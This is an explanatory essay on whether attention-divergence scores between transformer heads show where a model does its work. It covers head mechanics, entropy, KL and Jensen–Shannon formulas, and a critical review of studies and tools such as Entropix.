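# Do divergence scores between attention heads show where a transformer does its work?

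## What does an attention head do at a token, and what is being claimed about it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those used in ChatGPT and Claude. Given a text, it produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its attention heads are small units that carry information from earlier in the text to the point where the model is making its prediction. A large model can have a thousand or more. At one word, most heads may draw on the same earlier word, while at another they may draw on different ones. Several proposals measure this difference with an attention divergence score and treat a high score as a sign that the model is reasoning at that word, is unsure, or is about to make a mistake.

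To judge that reading, we need to know what an attention head does. We also need to know what "a sign" means here, because divergence scores can support claims of very different strength.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (hundreds in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020). Each layer contains an attention block, made up of many heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

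Both blocks add their output to the vector they receive instead of overwriting it, so each token position carries a running sum of its original vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

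### One head at one token

Take the text "The Colosseum is in", pretend that each word is a single token, and follow one head at the word "in".

The head has a few matrices whose values were fixed in training. One converts the stream at "in" into a short vector called the query. Two others convert the stream at every visible position, including "in", into a key and a value. Later positions are hidden because they contain the words the model has to predict. Textbooks often describe the query as what the current token is looking for and the key as what another token has to offer. This description is helpful, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that queries and keys play these roles.

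The head then multiplies the query with each key, number by number, sums the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives one score per position. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. With invented scores:

| Position | Score | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|
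| The | 1 | 0.10 |
| Colosseum | 3 | 0.76 |
| is | 0 | 0.04 |
| in | 1 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is this head's attention distribution at this token. Attention divergence scores start from lists like it.

The head then multiplies each position's value by that position's weight and adds up the results, so the sum consists mostly of the value from "Colosseum". A last matrix, the output projection, maps this short vector to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "in". The other heads in the layer do the same in parallel with their own matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' contributions add up, so it makes sense to ask what any single head contributed.

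According to the same paper, where a head reads from is completely separable from what it moves. The query and key matrices determine where it reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves. This matters for divergence scores because a head can put 0.76 of its weight on "Colosseum" and still add almost nothing to the stream if the value there is small. Attention sinks are one reason to take that possibility seriously. These are positions, such as the first token, that take much of a head's attention whatever the content.

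The MLP runs after the heads. It takes the stream at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts. So a head may well bring "Colosseum" to the last position while an MLP supplies "Rome". The MLP has no attention pattern to measure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the attention matrix as the only place in the transformer where all tokens interact with all others. A score built from attention distributions therefore leaves out whatever an MLP does at a token, except where the MLP's results alter the attention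 of later layers.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The scores borrow two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If a head puts all its weight on one of four positions, the entropy is 0 bits. If it puts a quarter on each, the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four positions allow. The distribution in the table has an entropy of about 1.2 bits. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Attention entropy describes a head's weights over positions in the text. It is easy to confuse with output entropy, which describes the model's probabilities for the next token. Attention entropy can be high when output entropy is low. For example, a head might spread its attention over the whole sentence while the model assigns nearly all the probability for the next word to "Rome".

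Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. At each position it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's weight to the second's, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's weights. Suppose one head splits its attention 0.5 and 0.5 between two positions and another splits it 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the first from the second is about 0.74 bits, and that of the second from the first is about 0.53 bits. Identical distributions give zero, but the order generally matters, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

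Cross-head divergence measures how much the heads at one token differ, usually by averaging each head's KL divergence from the mean of all the heads' attention distributions. A concentration score measures one head's KL divergence from a perfectly even spread of attention. Some papers also call this attention divergence, although it doesn't compare heads, and a good part of the evidence concerns concentration scores.

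Both are descriptions. Barez and colleagues say that information-theoretic quantities are highly useful for tracking how a model encodes information but do not directly establish causal mechanisms.

### What "more computation" can mean

A transformer with dense attention, the standard form, does no more arithmetic at a hard word than at an easy one in the same position. Each head compares the current token with every position it can attend to. It computes every score and multiplies every value by its weight, even when that weight is 0.0001.

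*SHINE* (2026), an engineering paper that counts operations for the Qwen3 models, puts this step at 4*NH* operations per layer for one new token, where *N* is the number of tokens in the context and *H* is the width of the residual stream. With 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this is about 16 million operations, regardless of how much the heads agree. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) breaks the operation count down further, and its entries for attention depend on the model's width, the number of heads and the context length, but not on the attention weights.

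The dimensions in *SHINE* also allow a rough estimate of how much of a layer's arithmetic a divergence score could concern. At the same width and context length, the MLP accounts for about three quarters of the operations, and comparing and mixing positions accounts for about 4 per cent. The latter share grows with the length of the text and would be around four fifths at 100,000 tokens. Later tokens therefore take more computation than earlier ones, but only because of their position.

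Some models do vary the amount of work from token to token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to some of them. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) compares two schemes that let the number of experts vary by token. One sent the first token of a sequence to about ten experts on average and gave more computation to tokens the model predicted badly. The other used about two experts at the first token, and its computation changed much less as prediction error rose.

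Other models repeat a block of layers a variable number of times. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) built one in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* and tested it on artificial tasks, because nobody can observe a token's true difficulty in natural language. On a synthetic language, they used the number of arithmetic operations as a proxy for complexity, and the number of repetitions rose with it (rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.65). But the models still failed on inputs larger than those in training despite the extra repetitions, so additional computation does not guarantee a better result even when it can be counted.

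Moosa and colleagues note that most large language models spend a fixed amount of computation on every token. In an ordinary dense transformer, therefore, "more computation at this token" can only mean that the output depends more on the processing there. Disturbing what the heads do at this token would then change the model's output more than the same disturbance elsewhere. Researchers have to specify which output they measured, because it could be the next token or one fifty tokens later, since later positions use keys and values from this one.

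### Three claims about a score

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about the insides of models using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in one particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. With divergence scores it is easy to make a claim from a higher rung than the evidence supports, so it helps to name the claims on each rung separately.

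**The predictive claim** is that the score forecasts an outcome, such as a wrong answer. For example, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) computes a concentration score for every head, averages it over all the tokens of the answer, and uses these averages to detect invented content. The averages cannot show which token went wrong, but the predictive claim does not require that.

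The evidence for a predictive claim is how well the predictor does on examples not used to build it. Researchers often report this as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a hallucinated answer) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A good AUROC is more impressive if the score also beats simple alternatives such as output entropy or answer length.

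The claim that high divergence means reasoning also requires a high score to mean the same thing across datasets and models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ranks positions in a text by simple signals, several of them taken from attention, and sets the direction of each signal separately for each dataset and model, because the direction that picks out the relevant positions varies. A predictor can still work with directions set this way, but the claim about reasoning fails if the direction for divergence scores varies too.

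**The localising claim** is that the score shows at which tokens more of the work happens. By the definition above, this is a claim about what would change if someone intervened in the model, so testing it requires intervening. The two standard methods are ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes a component, typically by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measures how the model's output changes. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test what that value causes.

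The Colosseum example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows the difference. Zeroing a head's output at "in" removes everything the head was carrying, including any information about the language of the sentence or the kind of statement being made. Suppose a researcher instead runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the head's output at "in", and inserts it into the run on "The Colosseum is in". The two texts differ only in the landmark, so if "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the head's output carried information about the landmark.

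To support the claim that a score shows where a transformer does its work, a researcher would intervene at many tokens, with both high and low scores, and check whether the score tracks the size of the effect. The test needs low-scoring tokens because they might matter just as much as the high-scoring ones. Barez and colleagues propose a general measure for such tests, the correlation between the importance a method assigns to a component and the measured effect of intervening on it.

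Ablating a head can also make it look much less important than it was, because some models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

A modest and respectable version of the localising claim is that the score only suggests where to look. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, describes HeadVis, a tool that plots heads by various metrics, on the grounds that heads at the extremes are often doing something interpretable. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, would accept that use, since they see observing attention patterns as a good way to generate hypotheses, which ablation then has to test.

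**The causal claim**, which is stronger still, is that the disagreement between heads, which the score measures, itself produces the outcome. If ablating a high-scoring head ruins the model's answer, this shows that the head mattered, but not that the disagreement did. The head may have mattered for reasons unrelated to how its attention differed from that of its neighbours.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example of a head that matters to a model's answers but does not do what it seems to do. In a Qwen model doing arithmetic with clock times, removing a set of five heads badly damaged the answers, and restoring the leading head's activity on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. That head seemed to select the operation. But when Quirke moved its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, the log-probability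 of the addition answer rose by 1.21, while a control transfer between problems with the same operation raised it by 1.34. The transferred activity carried general context from the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

Testing the causal claim for cross-head divergence would need the same kind of control. Making heads disagree more requires changing at least one head's weights, which also changes what that head adds to the residual stream. The test should therefore compare the effect of increasing disagreement with that of an equally large change to the heads' output that leaves their disagreement the same.

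## How are attention divergence scores calculated?

At one token, each of a layer's *H* heads has an attention distribution over the *T* positions it can attend to. Every attention divergence score is calculated from these distributions. The scores differ in what they compare each distribution with, and in whether they average the heads before or after measuring divergence. Because of this, two scores that are both called "attention divergence" can disagree about the same token, with one high and the other low.

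The weight that head h places on position j is pₕ(j), and the average of that weight over all the heads is m(j), the heads' mean distribution. The entropy of a distribution p is S(p) = −Σⱼ p(j) log p(j), and the KL divergence of p from q is KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ p(j) log [p(j)/q(j)]. Logarithms are natural, so the results are in nats.

### The formulas

The most direct way to compare two heads is the KL divergence of one from the other. Take four visible positions and two sharp heads, with weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01). The KL divergence of either head from the other is 4.39 nats. If the small weights shrink from 0.01 to 0.0001, it jumps to 9.21, although the heads were already attending to different positions. If one head's weight is exactly zero where the other's is not, it can be infinite. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse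 Attention* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded. It compares each head with the midpoint between the two:

JS(p₁, p₂) = ½ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₂ ‖ m)

For the two sharp heads, this divergence is 0.62 nats. Shrinking the small weights raises it only to 0.69, because it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693.

Cross-head divergence extends the same idea to all the heads in a layer:

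D = (1/H) Σₕ KL(pₕ ‖ m)

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula on models that describe images. With two heads, D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. With more heads, D differs from the average divergence over all pairs. Suppose 32 heads attend to 32 different positions. Every pair scores 0.69, so the average is also 0.69, while D is log 32, or 3.47. If the heads instead form two groups of 16, each attending to one position, the average is 0.36 and D is 0.69. D therefore responds much more strongly than the average to the number of different positions the heads attend to. But D stays small when only one head differs from the rest. If 31 heads attend to one position and the last head to another, D is only 0.14.

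A concentration score replaces the heads' mean with a perfectly even spread u, which gives every position a weight of 1/T:

C(pₕ) = KL(pₕ ‖ u) = log T − S(pₕ)

The second form follows because dividing by 1/T inside the logarithm adds log T, and the rest of the sum is minus the entropy. For a fixed number of positions, the concentration score therefore falls by the same amount as the head's entropy rises. Each sharp head in the example has an entropy of 0.17 nats, so its concentration score is 1.39 − 0.17 = 1.22. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (2026) uses a closely related measure, the Rényi entropy of each head. Rényi entropy is a family of measures with an adjustable parameter that sets how far the largest weights dominate the result, and ordinary entropy is one member.

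Another approach averages the heads' attention distributions and takes the entropy of the mean, S(m). *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides this entropy by log T, the largest entropy possible over T positions, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The concentration score of the mean distribution is log T − S(m), so dividing it by log T and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same score.

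The simplest measure of disagreement does without logarithms. It takes the absolute difference between each head's weight and the mean weight at every position, and averages over heads and positions:

A = (1/HT) Σₕ Σⱼ |pₕ(j) − m(j)|

In the example, each head differs from the mean by 0.48 at two positions and equals it at the other two, so A is 0.24. Summing over positions instead of averaging would give 0.96. The sum is easier to compare across texts, because the average shrinks as the context gains positions with almost no weight.

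Mean absolute deviation and cross-head divergence rank some cases differently. Suppose one pair of heads has weights (0.50, 0.50) and (0.55, 0.45), and another has (1.00, 0.00) and (0.95, 0.05). The absolute deviation is the same for both pairs, since corresponding weights differ by 0.05. The cross-head divergence of the second pair is about 14 times as large (0.018 against 0.0013 nats), because it uses logarithms of ratios, which are much more sensitive to a change from 0 to 0.05 than to one from 0.50 to 0.55.

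It also matters whether a score rises or falls as the heads disagree more. Entropix is a program that adjusts how a language model picks its next token, and Southbridge Research's *Entropixplained* lists a metric called "agreement" among its inputs from the attention patterns. In one of the rules that *Entropix* (2024) reproduces from the code, the program considers more candidate tokens as "agreement" falls. Mean absolute deviation is zero when the heads match perfectly and rises as they disagree, so if it replaced "agreement" in that rule unchanged, the program would consider fewer candidates the more the heads disagreed.

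### How the scores fit together

Two identities connect these quantities, and both take only a few lines to derive.

The logarithm in D splits into log pₕ(j) − log m(j), so D splits into two sums. The first sum, averaged over heads, is minus the heads' average entropy. In the second, log m(j) is the same for every head, so averaging the weights in front of it turns pₕ(j) into m(j), and the sum becomes the entropy of the mean distribution. The result is

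D = S(m) − (1/H) Σₕ S(pₕ)

Cross-head divergence is the entropy of the heads' average distribution minus the average of their entropies. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) presents the two forms as two interpretations of one quantity. In the example, the mean distribution (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.79 nats. Subtracting the heads' average entropy of 0.17 gives 0.62, as before.

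D is never negative, because it is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative. It also cannot exceed log H. Each head contributes a share of 1/H to the mean, so m(j) is at least pₕ(j)/H, and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most H. D reaches log H when no two heads put any weight on the same position, since every ratio is then exactly H. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) proves the more general result for non-overlapping distributions with unequal shares, where the maximum is the entropy of the shares. Early in a text, when T is less than H, D cannot exceed log T, because it is at most the entropy of the mean, which is itself at most log T.

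Suppose someone picks a head at random, draws a position according to that head's attention weights, and reveals only the position to a listener. D measures how much the listener learns about which head was picked. If the heads are identical, the listener learns nothing. In the example, position 1 makes the first head 99 per cent likely, while position 3 leaves the two heads equally likely. On average, the listener gains 0.62 of the 0.69 nats needed to identify the head with certainty.

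The second identity brings in the concentration score. A head's concentration score is log T minus its entropy, so the heads' average concentration score is log T minus their average entropy. Adding and subtracting S(m) gives

(1/H) Σₕ C(pₕ) = [log T − S(m)] + [S(m) − (1/H) Σₕ S(pₕ)] = C(m) + D

The average concentration of the heads equals the concentration of their mean distribution plus the cross-head divergence. In the example, 1.22 = 0.60 + 0.62. This is a case of the compensation identity, which *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) states for any reference distribution, whether or not it is uniform. Under this identity, the average KL divergence of a set of distributions from the reference equals their mean's divergence from the reference plus their average divergence from the mean. The same rule holds for some other measures, such as squared distance, but not in general for the Rényi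 version of KL divergence, so a study that uses Rényi entropy cannot rely on this split.

The second identity explains how a concentration score can rise together with cross-head divergence, D, without measuring it. If the mean distribution stays the same while the heads' distributions become more different from each other, each nat added to D adds a nat to the average concentration score. But the average concentration score also rises when all the heads concentrate on the same position, and D can then stay at zero.

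### What averaging the heads hides

Four pairs of heads over four positions show which differences each score picks up:

| Weights of the two heads | Cross-head divergence | Average concentration score | Average entropy of the heads | Entropy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.62 | 1.22 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| both (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 1.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
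| both (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| both (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Cross-head divergence is zero when two heads attend identically, whether they are sharp or diffuse, so a low value shows only that the heads agree. The average concentration score can't measure disagreement because it is the same whether two sharp heads attend to the same position or to different ones.

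The last column causes the most trouble in practice because entropy after averaging is 0.79 both for two sharp heads that disagree and for two identical heads that each split their attention between two positions. The values can match because S(m) is the heads' average entropy plus D, as rearranging the first identity shows. Disagreement makes up about four fifths of the entropy after averaging in the first row and none of it in the third.

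Li, Wu and colleagues describe tokens with high entropy after averaging across heads as gathering diffuse support from many positions. That is accurate for the layer as a whole, but not necessarily for any head in it. If 32 heads each attended to a single, different position, the entropy after averaging would be 3.47 nats, the same as if every head spread its attention evenly over those 32 positions.

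The same ambiguity affects Li, Liu and colleagues' use of entropy after averaging as evidence that heads attend to inconsistent parts of an image when a model names an object that isn't there. A high value on its own fits equally well with heads that agree perfectly and all spread their attention widely. Li, Liu and colleagues also calculate D separately, which isolates the disagreement.

A researcher who already has the attention weights can avoid the problem with almost no extra computation by reporting both D and the heads' average entropy. Readers can then add the two to get the entropy of the averaged attention distribution.

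### Getting one number per token

The formulas so far cover one layer at one token. For each token, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 32 values of D and 1,024 concentration scores. Researchers have to make several more choices to reduce these to one score per token.

One is which layers to use. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate D within each layer and then average over all the layers. Li, Wu and colleagues take their main score from a single middle layer, layer 20, which they chose to keep comparisons controlled and not because they claim it is the best. (They also tried a shallow and a deep layer.)

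One could instead pool the heads of every layer and compare each one with a single grand mean, but the score would then also measure differences between layers. By the compensation identity, the pooled score equals the average D within layers plus the average divergence of the layers' own means from the grand mean. If the heads within each layer of a two-layer model agreed completely but the two layers attended to different positions, the average within layers would be zero and the pooled score would be log 2.

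Researchers also have to decide which positions to include. Li, Liu and colleagues study where a model attends in an image, so for D they keep only the weights on image positions and rescale each head's weights to sum to one. A head with 2 per cent of its attention on the image then counts as much as a head with 90 per cent. For entropy after averaging, they also keep only the image positions but do not rescale, so the score depends on how much attention the image receives as well as on how evenly the heads spread it. For example, if attention is spread evenly over an image's 100 positions, the score without rescaling is 1.24 nats when the image gets 20 per cent of the attention and 3.07 when it gets 60 per cent. With rescaling, it is 4.61 in both cases. The identities above require the same distributions throughout, so they do not relate these two scores.

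For text, the corresponding choice is whether to keep the attention sink or drop it and rescale the remaining weights. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) say in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* that papers rarely report this choice, even though it can change which of two heads is judged more similar to a third.

Even the number of positions, T, can be unclear. In the main text of *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, each head's distribution covers the *t* tokens generated so far. The appendix also includes the prompt, and gives the number of positions as *t* − 1 in one sentence and *t* + 1 in the next. This affects a concentration score through log T. Going from *t* − 1 to *t* + 1 changes log T by 0.2 nats when *t* is 10 but only 0.002 when *t* is 1,000, so the discrepancy would mostly affect short texts.

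A study may also score words instead of tokens. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) add up the attention going to the pieces of a word and average the attention coming from them, so each word's weights still sum to one. Adding up the weights lowers a head's entropy or leaves it unchanged, because it erases any spread among the pieces of a word.

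The final step is to decide which scores count as high. Li, Wu and colleagues rank the tokens within each response and label the top and bottom 20 per cent. This avoids comparing raw values between responses of different lengths or difficulty. But it also means that every response has some high-entropy tokens, even if nothing difficult happens in it. With a fixed threshold, a response could have none, but the threshold would depend on the model and the length of the text.

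### Scores for tokens and scores for heads

Concentration scores for a whole answer form a grid, with one row per head and one column per token. For 1,024 heads and an answer of 500 tokens, the grid has 512,000 scores. Averaging each column gives a score per token, and averaging each row gives a score per head. Much of the literature reports the per-head scores.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* uses row averages. The pooling method matters here too, since in one test, taking each head's highest value instead of its average lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* pools its Rényi entropies over the answer in the same way. For a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calculates each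 head's normalised entropy for every sample, then averages over the samples to describe how selective a head is at a given layer. The induction score in the Transformer Circuits Thread is also a single number per head, the head's average attention between pairs of tokens where literal copying would require it.

Measures that compare heads can also be summed or averaged over a dataset. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer. For each pair of heads, they added up the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the tokens in their data, and then grouped the heads by similarity. This gives one number for each of the 10,296 pairs, but no scores for individual tokens. Wu and colleagues calculate the same divergence at each word and then average it over a collection of texts, so their procedure produces scores for single words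 as an intermediate step.

The order of these steps can change the answer. Suppose one head attends to the previous word at nouns and to the first word at verbs, and another head does the reverse. In a text with equally many nouns and verbs, both heads have the same average pattern, half on the previous word and half on the first. Comparing these averages would show no difference, although the heads differ at every noun and verb. Clark et al. and Wu et al. avoid this by comparing the heads first and pooling afterwards.

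Averages over a dataset can hide what happens at a particular token. Clark and colleagues measured the average entropy of BERT's heads over all tokens, and then at the special marker that opens each text alone. The two results were close in most layers. In the last layer, however, the entropy at the marker was 3.89 nats, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 49 positions, in texts of at most 128 tokens. This is probably because BERT's training used the marker's final vector to judge whether one passage followed another, which requires information from the whole text.

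## Why would disagreement between heads be a sign of internal work?

The link between disagreement and work is an interpretation that the formulas don't establish. Early research on how heads differ had little need for it, because researchers wanted to train better models or sort heads into types. They pooled their measurements over whole datasets. Later research used attention scores token by token as a model generated text.

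### Training heads to disagree

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018) worried that nothing in a transformer's design guarantees that its heads pick up different things. In *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, they added a reward for disagreement between heads to the training of a translation model. One version rewarded differences between the heads' values, another differences in the positions they attended to, and a third differences between their outputs.

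All three rewards improved Chinese-to-English translation. The ordinary model had a BLEU score (a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones) of 24.13. Rewarding different outputs raised it to 24.78, different values to 24.64, and different positions to 24.42. Using the output reward in every attention block raised it to 24.85, above the 24.56 of a larger model trained without any reward.

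So diversity among heads was useful, but the kind that attention divergence scores measure helped least. Li, Tu and colleagues measured how much the ordinary model's heads disagreed about positions and got a score of 0.007, on a scale where they give 1 as the maximum. They concluded that almost all the heads attend to the same positions, and that attending to different ones may not be the essential strength of multi-head attention.

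The 0.007 doesn't support that conclusion. For each pair of heads, the measure multiplies their weights at every position and adds up the products over the whole sentence. It then averages over all pairs, including each head paired with itself, and raises *e* to minus the result. That average equals the sum of the squared mean weights, m(j)², so the score depends only on the heads' mean distribution. Like entropy after averaging, it can't distinguish heads that differ from heads that all share that mean distribution. Heads that all spread their attention evenly agree completely, yet they get the highest possible score, 0.37. The sum also grows with sentence length, which lowers the score. Eight sharp heads that attend to eight different positions at every token of a 40-token sentence would score 0.007 too.

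The same flaw weakens the comparison between the rewards. A model could increase the positional reward by making every head's attention more diffuse, so the small gain in BLEU is poor evidence about whether disagreement over positions is useful.

*Low Rank Factorization for Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) reused the idea, trying one training term for disagreement between attention distributions and another for disagreement between the document vectors they produce. *Regularized Attentive Capsule Network for Overlapped Relation Extraction* (2020) also reused it, but compared only the heads' vectors, not their attention weights. Both papers encourage diverse heads because diverse heads should capture different features. That is a claim about how to train a good model, and it doesn't imply that a trained model does more work at the tokens where its heads differ.

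### Mapping what heads do

Clark and colleagues used their summed Jensen–Shannon divergences to place BERT's heads on a two-dimensional map. Heads with similar behaviour formed clusters, and heads in the same layer tended to lie close together. This similarity surprised them because Li, Tu and colleagues had found a benefit in encouraging heads to differ. They suggested that the redundancy might come from attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero during training. They said they wanted to understand what information the model had learned, not to explain its predictions.

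Two of their other findings are more relevant to the token-level idea. The first is that some heads specialise. One head attended from determiners (such as "the") to their nouns with 94 per cent accuracy, and another attended from direct objects to their verbs with 87 per cent accuracy.

The second concerns what a specialised head does when its specialty doesn't apply. At words that were not nouns, the direct-object head mostly attended to the separator, a marker at the end of each passage in BERT's input. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator. Clark and colleagues also estimated how sensitive BERT's output was to each attention weight, and found that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator would make very little difference. They speculated that attending to it is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing.

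### Entropix

Entropix used attention measures to help choose each token. A developer known as xjdr released it in 2024, hoping to give existing models something like the extended reasoning of OpenAI's o1 by changing only how they pick the next token.

*Entropix* bases its main decision on the model's output, not on attention. Its code first checks the output's entropy and varentropy, which is how much the surprise varies across the possible next tokens. If both are low, the program takes the most probable token. If entropy is high and varentropy is low, it inserts a token meant to make the model pause and clarify.

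Attention measures fine-tune how the next token is chosen. If the last token was already that pause token, higher attention entropy makes the next choice more random. If output entropy and varentropy are both high, higher attention entropy shrinks the pool of candidates instead. If output entropy is fairly low and varentropy is high, the pool widens as "agreement" falls. *Entropix* reproduces this last rule without the line that calculates the agreement score, so it is unclear whether "agreement" really falls as heads diverge.

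The evidence that any of this works is thin. The project's page, also titled *Entropix*, called the first evaluation results "incredible" but gave no figures. Kellogg (2024), in *Why is entropix important?*, was enthusiastic but had seen only gains over an unspecified baseline, and described the program as a fairly crude set of heuristics. Pierre-Carl Langlais, who got it running on another small model, told Durner that it definitely needed more testing (*Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"*). In the Hacker News thread *Detecting when LLMs are uncertain*, trq_, who had written up the method, still thought it was unclear whether the specific method was right. A critic in the thread complained of hype without benchmarks. A contributor to the project answered a different objection by arguing that models compute their own certainty internally and entropix only uses it.

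Later work mostly dropped the attention part of entropix. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025), which also adjusts sampling to the model's confidence, describes entropix as based on output entropy and leaves a comparison to future work. *cybernetic entropy control* adjusts sampling continuously as output entropy changes, and reports a 3 per cent gain in accuracy on the mathematics problem set MATH. Even if that gain holds up, it is not evidence for attention entropy or "agreement".

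*Attention Entropy Patterns* (keell0renz, 2024), a small project, set out to average attention entropy over all heads and layers at each token in four Llama 3.2 models, and to compare factual with creative prompts and correct with invented answers. For failed solutions to school mathematics problems, GPT-4o would mark where the reasoning went wrong, so that entropy there could be compared with entropy at ordinary tokens. This last comparison is close to the test that the token-level idea needs. The author later added that the research "did not show promising results", but published no figures with that remark, so it is weak evidence. The planned score also doesn't measure disagreement between heads, and averaging over every head could hide a signal that only a few of them carry.

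### Specialisation, indecision or error

Entropix's admirers interpret its main signal, output entropy, in psychological terms. Kellogg, in *What is entropix doing?*, takes high entropy to mean that the model is confused and about to hallucinate. People have given attention scores similar interpretations, but also ones that contradict Kellogg's.

A high score can be read as a sign that a head is doing work. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (2025) describes a head with high entropy as "involved in a lot of processing" and suggests deleting heads with low entropy. Unlike the quantities defined earlier, this entropy adds up the sizes of 400 coefficients that describe a head's whole attention pattern, so it compares heads rather than tokens. The paper calls the finding qualitative.

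Ballout et al. (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, interpret high entropy in a single head as uncertainty about which part of the input matters, or as a lack of specialisation. This is nearly the opposite of the first reading. It also fits cross-head divergence badly, because heads that all spread their attention widely have high entropy but diverge little from one another. Uncertainty would raise cross-head divergence if individual heads focused sharply on different parts of the input. But their attention weights would then look just like those of heads specialised for different jobs, so no score calculated from the weights alone could distinguish the two cases.

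The third reading is that disagreement signals error. *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass*, a hobbyist's blog post, lists higher attention entropy as a failure mode. It compares a prompt that a small model completed correctly with one where it wrongly gave Yangon as the capital of Myanmar. Attention reached 9 positions for the correct completion and 14 for the wrong one, but those are just the numbers of positions the model could see. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) takes a more careful approach, training a logistic regression to predict from each head's entropy whether an answer is correct. The regression can give some heads positive weights and others negative ones, so it can predict well even if high entropy means different things in different heads.

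Some researchers test both high and low values of an attention measure. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) needs to choose one layer of a model, and tries both the layer with the highest attention entropy and the layer with the lowest. Its rationale is that broad attention might be a useful cue, while narrow attention might mean that the model relies on specific evidence.

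*Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) uses attention entropy to judge how difficult a question about an image is. It normally averages the heads and then takes the entropy, but it also tests taking each head's entropy and then averaging. Both versions selected the same layers, gave similar thresholds and performed comparably. The difference between the two is exactly the cross-head divergence, so leaving disagreement out made almost no difference to the results. The useful signal here seems to have been how diffuse the heads' attention was, not how much the heads differed.

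### The argument in four premises

To get from a high cross-head divergence to the localising claim, someone has to accept roughly this:

1. A head's attention weights reflect what it contributes to the residual stream.
2. Individual heads are the right units to compare.
3. Differences in the score between tokens come from the model and not from the measure.
4. Disagreement between heads rises with the amount of work a token needs.

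The best argument for treating disagreement as a sign of internal work starts from the fact that only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, because MLPs process each token separately. If the next word depends on a name in one sentence and a "not" in another, heads have to bring in both, either directly to the current token or through an earlier token it attends to. A single head can attend to both positions, but it passes both values through the same matrices and adds them together. Two heads can keep the values separate more easily by attending to different positions, which makes the heads disagree.

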